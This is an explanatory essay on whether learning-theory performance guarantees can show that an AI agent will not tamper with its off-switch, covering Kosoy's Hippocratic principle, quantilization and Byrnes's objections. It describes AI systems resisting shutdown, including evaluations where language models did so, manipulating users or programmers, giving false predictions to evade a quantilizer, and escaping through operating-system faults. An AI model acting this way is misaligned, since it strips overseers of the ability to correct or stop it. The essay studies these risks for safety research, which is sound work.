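# Can a performance guarantee show that a learning agent will leave its off-switch alone?

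## Performance guarantees, learned representations and the off-switch

Learning theory is the mathematical study of algorithms that improve with data. Its main results are performance guarantees, theorems showing that an algorithm will do nearly as well as some benchmark under stated assumptions. Some AI safety researchers hope such theorems can also establish whether a capable artificial agent will let people switch it off. Whether they can depends on the theorems' assumptions about how the agent represents the world, and on why an agent would resist shutdown.

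Matolcsi, in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, gives learning theory's standard model of an agent. On each turn, the agent picks an action from a fixed list, the environment returns an observation, and a reward scores the turn (Matolcsi uses a loss instead, where lower is better). A policy assigns a probability to each action, given everything that has happened so far. The environment assigns a probability to each observation, given the history and the latest action. The agent knows how turns are scored but not which environment it is in, so it has to find out by acting. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, compare the agent to a doctor, who sees how a patient responds to the treatment given but not how the same patient would have responded to another.

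### PAC guarantees and regret bounds

The simpler kind of guarantee concerns a learner that only sorts things. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced it in 1984, and it goes by the name "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, illustrates it with a child looking through a picture book while an adult says which pictures show a dog. The child has to arrive at a rule, h, for sorting new pictures. The pictures come at random from some unknown distribution, and the error of h is the probability that it mislabels the next picture from that same distribution. A PAC guarantee has the form

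Pr[error(h) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the training pictures. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the learner has at least a 99% chance of ending up with a rule that gets no more than one picture in twenty wrong. The theory needs both allowances. A finite sample may miss rare kinds of picture, hence ε, and it may by bad luck be quite unrepresentative, hence δ.

The number of pictures required depends on how many rules the learner has to choose among. Say there are |H| of them, and one is correct. A rule with error above ε gets a random picture right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets m pictures in a row right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Summed over all the bad rules, the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|·e^(−εm). That falls to δ when

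m = (1/ε)·(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

For a million rules and the values of ε and δ above, 369 pictures are enough, and for a trillion rules, 645. The learner can then use any rule that fits all the pictures. But the guarantee covers only new pictures drawn from the same distribution. In Servedio's example, an animal that has learned on the savannah which plants are good to eat may find the knowledge useless in a rain forest.

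A learner that acts needs another yardstick, because its mistakes cost it something while it learns. Regret is how much less reward a learner earns than a stated benchmark, usually the best policy for the true environment. With a row of slot machines, the best policy is to play the best machine every time. If that machine pays μ* on average, and the machine the learner plays on round t pays μ(aₜ) on average, then regret over T rounds is

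Reg(T) = T·μ* − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)].

Foster and Rakhlin give an example with two options, which can be thought of as slot machines. The first always pays 1/2, and the second pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing. A player who always chooses the first earns 1/4 less per round on average than one who always chooses the second, or 250 less over a thousand rounds. This can happen to a player who follows the sensible-looking strategy of trying each machine once and then always playing the one with the better average so far. One time in four, the second machine pays nothing on its first try, and the player never goes back to it.

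A regret bound is a proved upper limit on regret. It is sublinear if the average regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. One algorithm that achieves this is UCB (upper confidence bound). It estimates each machine's payout, adds a margin for error that shrinks the more it plays that machine, and plays the machine with the highest total. If it picks a poor machine, the margin on that machine must have been wide, and playing it narrows the margin, so this cannot go on for long. For A machines and T rounds, Foster and Rakhlin prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the regret is at most a constant times √(A·T·log(A·T/δ)). Ignoring the logarithm, quadrupling the number of rounds doubles the bound on total regret and halves the bound on average regret per round.

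Unlike slot machines, some environments change when the agent acts. The benchmark is then the best policy for the whole environment, and the usual proofs also assume that there are no traps, which are states from which the agent can never make up the lost reward.

### When the truth is not on the list

All of this assumes a hypothesis class, which is the set of possible environments or rules that a learner can consider, such as the million rules for dog pictures. Learning theory needs some such restriction. Foster and Rakhlin note that if a learner rules nothing out in advance, the number of examples it needs grows with the number of possible inputs, which comes close to having to see every input.

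If the truth is in the class, the problem is realizable. The calculation for the picture book assumed as much when it supposed that one rule was correct. If the truth is not in the class, the problem is nonrealizable and the learner is misspecified. An agnostic guarantee is a bound for a learner that may be in this position. It compares the learner with the best member of the class, whether or not that member is right. Write OPT for the lowest error that any rule in the class achieves. The agnostic version of the PAC guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

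error(h) ≤ OPT + ε.

Suppose the best rule in the class mistakes wolves for dogs and errs on 20% of pictures. An agnostic guarantee with ε = 0.05 then allows the learned rule to err on up to 25%. The guarantee holds, but it only limits how much worse the learned rule can be than the best rule in the class. Agnostic learning also needs more data. Cutting ε by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many examples in the realizable case and about a hundred times as many in the agnostic case.

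Learning outside the hypothesis class, called agnostic learning, is harder for agents that act. It is one of the main concerns of the research programme that Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Haifa, has built on the idea that learning theory can help make AI safe. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) report in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that agnostic learning usually requires an impractical amount of data in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring.

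This matters because real agents mostly cannot expect to have the true hypothesis on their list, since they are part of what they have to model. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts someone playing a video game, who sits outside the game and might in principle hold all of it in mind, with an agent that lives inside its environment. The second agent is smaller than its world, so it cannot contain a complete and detailed model of that world. Self-reference adds another difficulty. Matolcsi points out that if the agent's model included the agent, the agent could follow a policy of doing the opposite of whatever the model predicted, and the model would be wrong.

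Other agents cause the same problem. In Kosoy and Pathak's example, Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy comes from some class H. But a strategy that does well against everything in H may not belong to H. If Bob's strategy is outside H, Alice faces a strategy she never considered. Finding a class that avoids this is known as the grain of truth problem.

The claim that an agent can never have the whole truth in its hypothesis class is slightly too strong, though. Demski and Garrabrant allow that a small agent might know the exact laws and starting conditions of its universe but be unable to work out most of what follows from them. That knowledge is little help to an ordinary Bayesian learner, which judges each hypothesis by the probability it gives to what the learner sees, and so has to know what the hypothesis implies. The self-reference obstacle can also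 be avoided, at least in theory, with a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle, and gives a random answer when a definite one would lead to contradiction. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth and colleagues, 2025) uses such oracles to construct a class of strategies in which players can give some probability to one another's best play. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes idealized agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and whose hypothesis class contains the universe they inhabit.

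Wyeth and colleagues consider the grain of truth problem solved. A year later, Kosoy and Pathak count the work as progress on a problem that is still open. Nobody can build the agents in this work, because agents with reflective oracles need unlimited processing power, as Demski and Garrabrant observe. The British government's AI Security Institute wants guarantees for agents that can run on actual hardware, and its research agenda, *Learning Theory*, lists this among its unsolved problems.

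### Fixed and open-ended representations

A hypothesis class also needs a representation, which is the set of features, states or concepts in which a learner describes its environment. Servedio's learners receive each object as a list of attributes, such as whether it is red or whether it is made of metal, and their rules can mention only those attributes. For an agent that acts, the simplest representation is a table with a row for every state and a column for every action. A robot that can be in any of twenty rooms, with four possible moves, has a table of eighty cells. Even if it learns every cell perfectly, it will never form the concept of a corridor.

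Some learners make new features, but only from a fixed set. In a technique that Servedio calls feature expansion, the learner takes n yes-or-no attributes, forms every "or" statement that combines up to k of them or their opposites, and treats each statement as a new attribute. With ten attributes and k = 2, this gives at most 400 new ones. The list is fixed before the learner sees any examples, so the theorist still knows how large the hypothesis class is.

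An open-ended representation is one that the learner keeps extending and revising, with no fixed list of concepts given in advance. A child who sorts animals by where they live puts whales with the fish, then moves them after learning the concept of a mammal. Steven Byrnes (2021), a safety researcher who takes the human brain as a model for future AI, gives a more ambitious example in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the range of human ability.) He imagines a system that is helping to invent a microscope. The system notices a possible link between lenses and symplectic transformations, a piece of abstract mathematics, studies them, and returns with better concepts for the job.

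|H| is hard to determine for a learner that invents new concepts, because nobody can list in advance the rules it will state in them. Its goals may also change as it learns. Demski and Garrabrant call it an "ontological crisis" when something an agent values has no place in its improved model of the world.

### Why an agent might keep itself switched on

Tampering means any act by which an agent stops people from using its off-switch or stops the switch from working, including influencing the person who would press it. An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown without resistance or manipulation.

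An agent can have a reason to disable its off-switch without being afraid to die, because for most goals, being switched off means achieving less. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) concludes that disabling the switch becomes one of the steps in fetching the coffee. For example, an agent might earn one unit of reward per minute for a hundred minutes, with an even chance that its operator will switch it off after forty. It can expect 70 units if it leaves the switch alone, but it gets 99 if it spends the first minute disabling the switch.

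*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a result of Turner and colleagues about agents that maximize their long-run average reward. Formal models often treat shutdown as a state that leads only back to itself, so an agent that enters it gives up every other future. If an agent could end up permanently in any of three states, one of them shutdown, and rewards are assigned at random without favouring any state, shutdown is the best option only one time in three. With more alternatives, it is best even less often. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* objects that they then move, without much argument, from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources. That seems a fair complaint about the larger claim that such agents would disempower humanity, but it doesn't affect the argument that they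 have an incentive to tamper with the off-switch.

An agent's incentive to disable its off-switch depends on its goal and on what it knows. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses a robot that can disable its switch before a human can press it. A robot that takes its reward function for granted has reason to disable the switch, unless the human is perfectly rational. A robot that is unsure what the human wants can have reason to leave the switch alone, because the human's decision to press it is evidence of what the human wants. *Shutdown Safety Valves* considers giving the agent the main goal of being switched off. One risk it discusses is that the agent might first launch other powerful AI systems to make sure it is switched off.

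Evidence from existing systems is mixed. Schlatter and colleagues gave language models a series of questions and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would run a shutdown script. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that the resistance came largely from one of the thirteen models, Grok 4. A newer evaluation, *ShutdownMod* (2026), covers seven models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5, mostly while they work on programming tasks. One reason agents gave for not complying was that the task came first, which is the coffee argument in practice.

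### The question Byrnes raised

Kosoy's programme starts with desiderata, precise conditions that would make any algorithm that met them safe, and then looks for algorithms with a proved regret bound for those conditions. In 2021 Byrnes asked whether a proof that an agent will score well also shows that it won't seize its off-switch, if seizing the switch would lead to a bad score but the proof contains nothing about switches. Byrnes could not point to a flaw in this inference but still distrusted it.

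Kosoy thinks a suitable regret bound is enough, because an agent that tampered with its off-switch would lose more reward than the bound allows. Byrnes expects that, for learners that can invent concepts, nobody will prove such a bound without first ruling out dangers such as tampering one by one. Others think obeying shutdown is a separate property from performing well and needs its own proof.

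## The view that a performance guarantee is enough

Kosoy starts with the condition she wants an algorithm to meet, whereas much AI safety research starts with a kind of algorithm, such as today's neural networks, and looks for ways to make it safe. Any algorithm she finds mainly serves to show that the condition can be met, and she is willing to drop that algorithm if a better one turns up. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for her research group CORAL, lists as one aim proving that methods of making AI safe are effective "under clear, well-defined assumptions".

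She wants proofs for two main reasons. One is that people may get only one try with a very capable AI. The other, which she gives in Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, is that experiments are a poor guide to systems that nobody has built yet. A trend that researchers measure may hold for every existing system and then break in more capable ones, and without a theory they would have no warning.

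She starts with a heavily simplified version of the problem and removes the simplifications one at a time. In an early result, she assumed that the user's most likely action is always the best one. In a later one, she assumed only that the user sometimes takes the best action and never falls into a trap. She also goes through the dangers that worry other safety researchers, to check that her assumptions don't accidentally rule any of them out.

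### The indirect argument

A regret bound is only about the score, so whether it makes an agent safe depends on what the score measures. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* gives a deliberately silly example: if the objective is not to kill anyone, then a proof that the AI will score well is a proof that it won't kill many people. Applied to the off-switch, the argument goes like this:

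1. *Premise.* The score reflects what the user wants, so an agent that tampers with its off-switch loses at least some amount c compared with the best policy.
2. *Premise.* A theorem limits the agent's regret to at most B, provided that certain assumptions hold.
3. *Premise.* Those assumptions do hold for this agent, its user and its surroundings.
4. *Premise.* B is smaller than c.
5. If the agent tampered, its regret would be at least c (from 1), which is more than B (from 4).
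6. But its regret is at most B (from 2 and 3).
7. So the agent does not tamper.

Regret bounds usually limit an average, so the conclusion is only that the agent rarely tampers. How rarely depends on B and c.

If the first premise is false, a performance guarantee can make tampering more likely. The agent described earlier could expect 70 units of reward if it left its switch alone and 99 if it disabled the switch. It forgoes 29 units by leaving the switch alone, so a tight regret bound would practically guarantee tampering. Kosoy therefore needs an objective for which the first premise is true. She also needs the agent to do well on that objective without a full specification, because nobody knows how to write down everything people care about. In her protocols, the agent has to learn much of the objective from the user.

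If the premises are true, the argument rules out every form of tampering, because each would lower the agent's performance by at least c. This includes cutting a wire, lying to the operator, and methods no human has thought of.

### The comparison with cryptography

Byrnes found this too easy, and Kosoy replied with an analogy, which is included in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*. Cryptographers prove that a protocol is secure if a certain function is one-way, meaning easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The usual example is multiplying two large prime numbers. Any computer can do it quickly, but cryptographers believe an ordinary computer can't recover the primes from the product if they are large enough.

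A typical proof supposes that some attacker can break the protocol, by whatever method, and shows how to use that attacker to reverse the function. If nobody can reverse the function, there is no such attacker. Kosoy's point is that cryptographers therefore don't need to list the possible attacks. The indirect argument has the same form, since it supposes that the agent tampers and shows that this would break the regret bound.

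Kosoy adds that such proofs take a lot of hard work and still rest on assumptions that nobody knows how to prove, though people have high confidence in them. She hopes for something similar in AI. In the interview with Petillo, she says that researchers might at least show that an algorithm is safe if certain conjectures hold, and have strong evidence for those conjectures.

The logic of the analogy seems sound­, but the evidence for the assumptions is harder to match.

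Conjectures in cryptography can turn out to be false, but they concern mathematical functions that anyone can try to reverse, and people have spent decades trying to reverse the important ones. Some of Kosoy's assumptions concern people, for example that a user can judge the risk of disaster in the next hour. That assumption has no comparable record of testing, and it may hold for one user or task and fail for another. Kosoy accepts part of this. She expects a final risk analysis to depend on some numbers that are very hard to work out from first principles, because humans are involved, and she wants cautious margins of error on them.

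Failure is also easier to define in cryptography. If an attacker reads a secret message, the protocol has failed. For an AI, someone has to define what going wrong means, and if the definition leaves something out, the theorem can be true and the AI can still be dangerous. Even in cryptography, the theorem covers only what its model includes, so a thief may still get in by finding the password on a sticky note.

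### The Hippocratic principle

In March 2021 Kosoy proposed a definition she called the Hippocratic principle, under which an AI should not make things worse, according to the user's own beliefs, than they would be if the user handled them alone. If you have such an AI and are deciding whether to run it or keep looking for a better design, running it is at least as good by your own beliefs.

The formal version considers many possible universes, each a hypothesis about the world and the user, and weights them by how probable the AI initially thinks they are. For a universe u and a time T at which someone takes stock, let V_user(u, T) be the value that the user can expect, by her own standards, if she works alone. Let V_AI(u, T) be the value she can expect if the AI is running. The principle requires that, for every T,

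E[max(0, V_user(u, T) − V_AI(u, T))] ≤ ε,

where E is the average over universes and ε is a small number.

The maximum with zero prevents gains in one universe from making up for losses in another. Suppose there are ten equally probable universes, and the AI makes things better by 10 in nine of them and worse by 50 in the tenth. On average it improves things by 4. But the formula counts only the loss, which averages 5 across all ten, so the AI fails the test if ε is 1. The condition must also hold for every T, which Kosoy describes as comparing keeping the AI on with turning it off at any given moment.

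An AI can meet the condition trivially by leaving everything to the user. Kosoy then described an AI that meets the condition and is still useful.

### Timeline-driven learning

In Kosoy's proposal, the user is working on a hard task, such as building a defence against dangerous AI. She and the AI share a keyboard, so each can type anything the other can. At every step, the AI either types something or delegates, meaning it lets the user type. Kosoy took delegation from her earlier work on delegative reinforcement learning. The user also keeps reporting a timeline, a forecast of when she will succeed or fail if she gets no more help. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* gives an example in which she puts her chance of success in the next hour at 0.01% and her chance of failure at 0.01%, leaving a 99.98% chance that she will still be working.

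At first the AI mostly delegates and watches. It learns what the user tends to do and which actions lead her to raise her forecast. In time it may predict how an action will turn out better than she can.

The AI could then do whatever leads to the best forecast, but forecasts can improve for bad reasons. In Byrnes's example, a cannabis brownie makes the user more optimistic about the task and less likely to finish it. A manipulative message might do the same. Kosoy counts such corruption of the user or the user's reports as failing the task, but an AI that receives only the forecasts would count it as success. Copying the user is not enough either, because she may take risks herself. Byrnes imagines a user who plays Russian roulette once and survives, after which the AI signs her up for more.

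Kosoy's solution is a form of quantilization, an idea of Jessica Taylor's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem Taylor had in mind with an AI that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. While an optimizer might consider a thousand courses of action and take the best, a quantilizer might pick at random from the best hundred. The courses of action come from a trusted source, which in Kosoy's proposal is the AI's model of what the user might do.

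In Byrnes's worked example, the AI draws five independent samples of what the user might do in the next hour and picks the one it expects to lead to the best forecast. Suppose the user is 99% sure that she will get through the hour without disaster, and her judgement is sound. Each sample then has at most a 1% chance of leading to disaster. An optimizer that always mistook disaster for the best option could choose it every time. If the AI in the example made the same mistake, it could choose disaster only when at least one of the five samples led to it, and the chance of that is at most 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%.

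More generally, if the user's policy leads to disaster with probability p and the AI picks from the best fraction q of what she might do, the risk is at most p/q. Here that is 0.01 divided by 1/5, or 0.05. A smaller q gives the AI more freedom to improve on the user but weakens the limit on the risk. *When to use quantilization* reports Taylor's proof that quantilizing gets the highest possible score when no action may be more than a set number of times as likely for the AI as for the user.

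### When the AI may take over

The AI may take over for an hour only if it can show that this raises the user's chance of eventual success. Suppose she puts that chance at 30%, and the risk of disaster if the AI takes over is at most 5%. If there is no disaster, she ends the hour with a new chance of success, s. The AI needs 0.95 × s to be more than 0.30, so s must be above about 31.6%. If the user already had a 96% chance, the AI would have to keep delegating, because even if success were certain whenever disaster was avoided, her overall chance could be as low as 95%.

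The forecasts have to cover short periods because the tasks are hard. A user with a 30% chance of success has a 70% chance of failure, and five times 70% is more than 100%, so it sets no limit. But she may expect to fail eventually and still be confident about the next hour. At the end of that hour she makes a new forecast. The AI knows that she is probably uncorrupted, so it can treat an improvement as genuine and consider taking over again.

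This can't go on indefinitely if each hour is risky. At a worst-case risk of 5% an hour, a user who starts at 30% would need a forecast above 100% to justify a twenty-fourth hour. With the 0.01% hourly risk in the earlier example, the limit is about 2,400 hours. The method therefore suits a user in no immediate danger, which is the case Kosoy assumes.

This protocol limits tampering with an off-switch even though it never mentions one. If the user would do something that disables the switch in one hour out of a thousand, the AI will do it in at most one hour out of two hundred. Kosoy makes a related argument about an AI that its user wants to upgrade. To resist the upgrade, the AI would need a strategy that stays close to what the user might do anyway and ends with her giving a favourable forecast. Kosoy thinks such a strategy is unlikely to exist.

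She regards the Hippocratic principle as one way to make corrigibility precise. People want an AI to accept correction in case they made a mistake when they built it. But the same mistake might make the AI resist correction, so they have to get something right from the start. Under the Hippocratic principle, they have to make sure the AI has the right information about what the user does and wants.

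However, the limit on tampering gets much weaker over longer periods. If the AI can make a course of action five times as likely in each hour, then over ten hours it can make a sequence of them almost ten million times as likely. One reader of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* worried that an AI could use this to pursue its own ends through a series of steps that each look human. Kosoy answers that the AI in her protocol doesn't plan across the hours, but aims only for a good forecast from the user at the end of each one. That answers the objection as long as the forecasts are sound, but it relies heavily on them.

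The same multiplication makes the AI useful. In Kosoy's chess example, the AI would repeatedly steer towards positions that the user considers good but could reach alone only with luck. Over a whole game it would play much better than the user, though not as well as a program free to make any move. She concedes that such an AI might lose to an unrestricted and dangerous one, and calls the restriction "the price of safety".

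Byrnes accepts much of this. As far as he can tell, if the AI accurately predicts what the user will do and how she will later judge the results, then what it types is no more dangerous than what she would type without it. He also thinks that small prediction errors would not necessarily invalidate the proof. But he doubts that anyone could prove that a sufficiently capable AI predicts that accurately.

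### Two limits that Kosoy acknowledges

Timeline-driven learning assumes that the AI can learn a good model of the user. In earlier work on an AI that learns the user's beliefs by asking questions, Kosoy discussed what happens without such an assumption. She considered a regret bound that evaluates the AI's performance using those beliefs, and noted that if the beliefs are too complex for the AI to model, the bound guarantees nothing. The AI might then be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe without being able to know that it shouldn't.

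Kosoy replied by adding a second condition that doesn't depend on an accurate model of the user. It compares the AI with a fairly safe baseline policy, such as imitating a human. The comparison involves two agents and some future event, such as the arrival of a better AI. The first agent follows the baseline until the event, and the second follows the learning algorithm. After the event, both act as well as possible according to the user's beliefs. The algorithm's "dangerousness" is how much worse the second agent does. Kosoy included the event because the condition might otherwise allow an AI to leave the present unharmed while destroying opportunities that a better AI could have used.

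Kosoy applied this to shutdown. Suppose the user wants to switch the AI off, the baseline is to comply, and the user loses one unit of value for every hour of delay. An AI that blocks the switch for three hours and then gives in has a dangerousness of 3. One that permanently harms the user to prevent another attempt might have a dangerousness of 1,000. A limit of 5 rules out the second AI but allows the first. Kosoy acknowledges that an AI with low dangerousness might resist for a short time before it complied. Such a limit is a weaker guarantee than never tampering, even if it excludes the worst cases.

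She was also unsure whether an AI could meet the condition. The AI can test how well it predicts the user's answers without assuming much about the user's beliefs, and it can return to the baseline when it is unsure. But her scheme might need the AI to argue against its own claims so that the user can spot misleading ones. The AI would then have to be certain that no counterargument would change the user's answer, which it can't establish by experiment.

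The other limit is that the condition and the proof cover only the AI's intended outputs, which in timeline-driven learning are the keystrokes. A running program can affect the world in other ways, for example by exploiting a fault in the computer's operating system. If an AI disabled its off-switch that way, it would not have typed anything, so the regret bound would not apply. As a separate safeguard, Kosoy proposes running the AI under a form of encryption that isolates it from the machine underneath. This would take so much extra computing power that the safe AI might not compete with unsafe ones. She also suggests formally verifying the software and hardware, to show that the AI can't break out and that very little information leaks. Byrnes leaves unintended outputs aside because he thinks the intended ones are the harder part.

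## The view that the dangers must be ruled out first

Byrnes disputes the second premise of the indirect argument, that there is a theorem limiting the AI's regret. He thinks that if an AI can invent new concepts, nobody will prove such a theorem for it without first solving the safety problems the theorem was supposed to solve.

### Goals whose concepts change

An agent that keeps learning also keeps changing the concepts that define its goal. For example, a child who learns that whales are mammals stops counting them as fish. If an AI with the goal of protecting fish made the same discovery, it might stop protecting whales, or it might decide that its goal had been to protect sea creatures all along. The original goal doesn't determine which. This is a small example of what Demski and Garrabrant call an ontological crisis.

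Byrnes calls the problem "concept extrapolation" in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). The things people want an AI to care about, such as helpfulness or human flourishing, are loose bundles of associations that shift as the AI learns. Suppose an AI wants to be corrigible and could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. Doing so would fit some of the associations of corrigibility and clash with others. A person would think it over and keep checking how they felt. Byrnes doesn't know what an AI would do. It might form a preference almost at random, dislike every option and do nothing, or replace its confused concept with better ones that it doesn't care about.

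Byrnes suspects that people underestimate the problem because of how they use phrases like "human flourishing". Someone who asks whether a strange new way of life counts as human flourishing is largely asking whether it seems good to them, so the answer is bound to agree with their values. An AI that has learned the phrase as a pattern doesn't have this check. One reader objected that Claude Opus, a language model made by Anthropic, already reasons in detail about fairly unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions from its training. Byrnes had anticipated a similar objection, and thinks the odd cases people try on language models aren't really new to them, because the internet is full of science fiction. That may be true, but it makes his claim hard to test, since a case someone thinks of may already be in a story. He also admits that his expectation of blatant rather than subtle failures is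 "a vibe, without much of a crisp argument".

One possible solution is to state the goal in concepts so precise that no discovery could make them ambiguous. Byrnes knows of no such goal that would also be safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly and useful against other, dangerous AIs. Corrigibility is an unpromising candidate because it requires distinguishing between informing people and manipulating them. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) argues that this distinction is hard to draw because people's own goals are unsettled and easy to influence. Without it, an AI can't be sure whether it is manipulating the person who holds the off-switch.

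Kosoy also works on this problem, though she dislikes the name "ontological crisis" because she thinks it presupposes one way of looking at it. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) she asks how an agent can have a goal about something it doesn't directly observe, such as the number of people with malaria. A regret bound doesn't carry over to such a goal under the obvious fix, which is to score each observation by the average value of the situations that might lie behind it. Suppose a world without malaria is worth 1 point and a world with it is worth 0, and when clinics report no cases there is a 90% chance that the disease is gone and a 10% chance that officials are hiding it. A report of no cases then scores 0.9 whichever is true, so the AI can meet a regret bound on that score while people are still dying of malaria.

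### What a proof would have to contain

In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes begins his argument about proofs by supposing that some class of advanced learners has trouble when their concepts change, and that only a special mechanism can prevent it. The mechanism would keep a learner's goal attached to the right thing as the concepts around it changed, but he leaves the details vague because nobody has invented it. He also supposes that a learner without the mechanism ends up scoring badly.

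No theorem can therefore guarantee low regret for the whole class. A learner might do perfectly for 1,000 steps, then revise its concepts, lose track of its goal and earn 0.2 less per step than the best policy from then on. Its regret would be 1,800 after 10,000 steps and 19,800 after 100,000. Its average regret approaches 0.2 per step, so no sublinear regret bound can cover it. A theorem with such a bound can cover only learners that have the mechanism, and its proof has to show that the mechanism works, which requires solving the safety problem.

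The same thing happens with slot machines. No sublinear regret bound holds for every player who always chooses the machine with the highest average payout so far, because some of these players get stuck with the worse machine. UCB has such a bound because it adds a margin for error to each average, and the proof has to include an argument about what that margin does.

This example supports Byrnes's logic, but it also suggests that the logic might not be much of a problem for Kosoy. The margin is ordinary statistics, and proving the bound doesn't require a separate theory of the danger of giving up too early. If someone could describe the goal-keeping mechanism in similar terms, the proof might look like those already in textbooks. Byrnes expects otherwise. He notes that existing proofs of regret bounds, including some of Kosoy's, are standard statistical learning theory and contain nothing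 about agents that deceive people or seize their off-switches. He suspects that a proof for much more capable learners, if anyone could find one at all, would have to include a long discussion of such dangers.

An AI might lose track of its goal without lowering its score. It might, for example, manipulate its programmers into changing the objective. A proof could then ignore the mechanism, but the regret bound wouldn't rule out the manipulation. Byrnes assumes that Kosoy would redefine the objective so that manipulation did lower the score. The proof would then have to deal with the mechanism.

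The indirect argument is still valid. If someone proved the bound and the other premises were true, the AI would rarely tamper. The objection is also consistent with Kosoy's comparison with cryptography, since cryptographers still have to design a protocol that can withstand attack. The objection concerns how much unstated work is needed to establish the second premise, and it depends on whether capable learners need a mechanism of this kind.

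### Learning by trial and error in thought

Byrnes's argument about learning gives a reason to think they do. He begins with the simplest Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis on a list and updates the probabilities after every observation. It doesn't seem to be trying to do anything. Byrnes thinks that if a learner like this could become superhuman, it might have no hidden aims to worry about, but he doubts that it could get anywhere near human level in the ways that matter.

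His test case is timeline-driven learning. Suppose the user is writing an essay about AI safety and is about to type an original idea. The AI can predict the results better than she can only if it has already had the idea and worked through its consequences.

Byrnes compares having ideas to playing a video game. A thinker can make many moves, such as trying an analogy or asking whether a pattern generalizes, and each affects which moves make sense next. With ten options at every point, there are a trillion chains of twelve thoughts. Some hints come early, but often the thinker finds out only much later whether a line of thought was worth pursuing. Byrnes argues that in both games and thinking, the only reliable way to succeed is to try things repeatedly and learn which ones work. When the moves are changes to the learner's own picture of the world, he calls this "RL-on-thoughts", where RL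 is reinforcement learning. People do it even while lying motionless in bed, finding some thoughts rewarding and others unpleasant.

Once the AI that is helping to invent a microscope notices a possible link between lenses and symplectic transformations, it has to make understanding those transformations a temporary goal, with smaller goals under it. It may reread a linear algebra textbook because it expects that to help. It also has to learn which of its own habits of thought lead to understanding, so that it can use them more often.

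Such an AI has aims before it has a good model of the world, because it needs them to build the model. As in the coffee argument, it may realize that being switched off would keep it from its goal, which here is to learn about lenses. Byrnes expects that by default it would work out that controlling the switch is useful, find a clever way to control it, and do so.

Quantilization doesn't obviously help, because it limits what the AI types but not its reasoning while it learns to predict the user. An AI with its own aims could get around the limit by giving false predictions. Suppose the true chance that the user will do something in the next hour that disables the switch is one in a thousand, but the AI puts it at one in two. If the system draws five samples from that prediction, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them disables the switch. The AI then only has to predict that the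 user will be pleased with the result.

Kosoy could answer that these are prediction errors, which a regret bound on the predictions would rule out. But Byrnes doubts that anyone can prove such a bound for a learner that may have a reason to make the errors. He thinks it might be possible to build an AI that imitates how people come to understand the world, as well as what they type, though that would be a different research programme, closer to his own.

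The step from learning to tampering is the weakest part of this argument. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes writes that an AI has this sort of incentive if it has preferences about the future, especially the distant future, but that not every motivation leads to it. An AI could also have other desires that outweigh the incentive. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gives a human parallel for a related incentive, to protect one's goals from change. A man who has long campaigned for nuclear disarmament would refuse a meditation course that left him content with the world as it is. But people also welcome some changes in what they want and see them as growing wiser. Byrnes still considers the incentive a strong default, because he thinks an AI with no preferences about the future would achieve very little and more effective AIs would soon outcompete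 it.

Kosoy agrees that a capable AI has to learn by acting on its own thoughts. She was already trying to formalize this when Byrnes raised the point, and she doesn't think it invalidates her approach.

### Inner misalignment

An AI is inner misaligned if it pursues something other than the objective it receives a score for. Outer alignment is the separate question of whether that objective is what people want. Byrnes considers timeline-driven learning outer aligned, because an AI that accurately predicted the user's actions and later forecasts would be doing what she wanted.

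Byrnes describes two ways in which inner misalignment could arise. In one, training shapes a large neural network by trial and error, and a planner with its own goal, which researchers call a mesa-optimizer, forms inside it. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes and produced people who use contraceptives. In the other, programmers build the planner themselves and steer it with rewards, but its goal has to refer to things in a model of the world that it learned on its own. Byrnes compares this to a person whose brain rewards them for food, social status and thousands of other things, and who is trying to get out of debt.

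He mostly works on the second kind, which he calls a steered optimizer. Its model of the world has no labels a programmer could read. In his review of 2024, *My AGI safety research*, he describes the brain's learned concepts as a huge number of entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". Anyone who wants a similar AI to care about people's welfare has to attach that goal to the right entries and keep it attached as the entries change.

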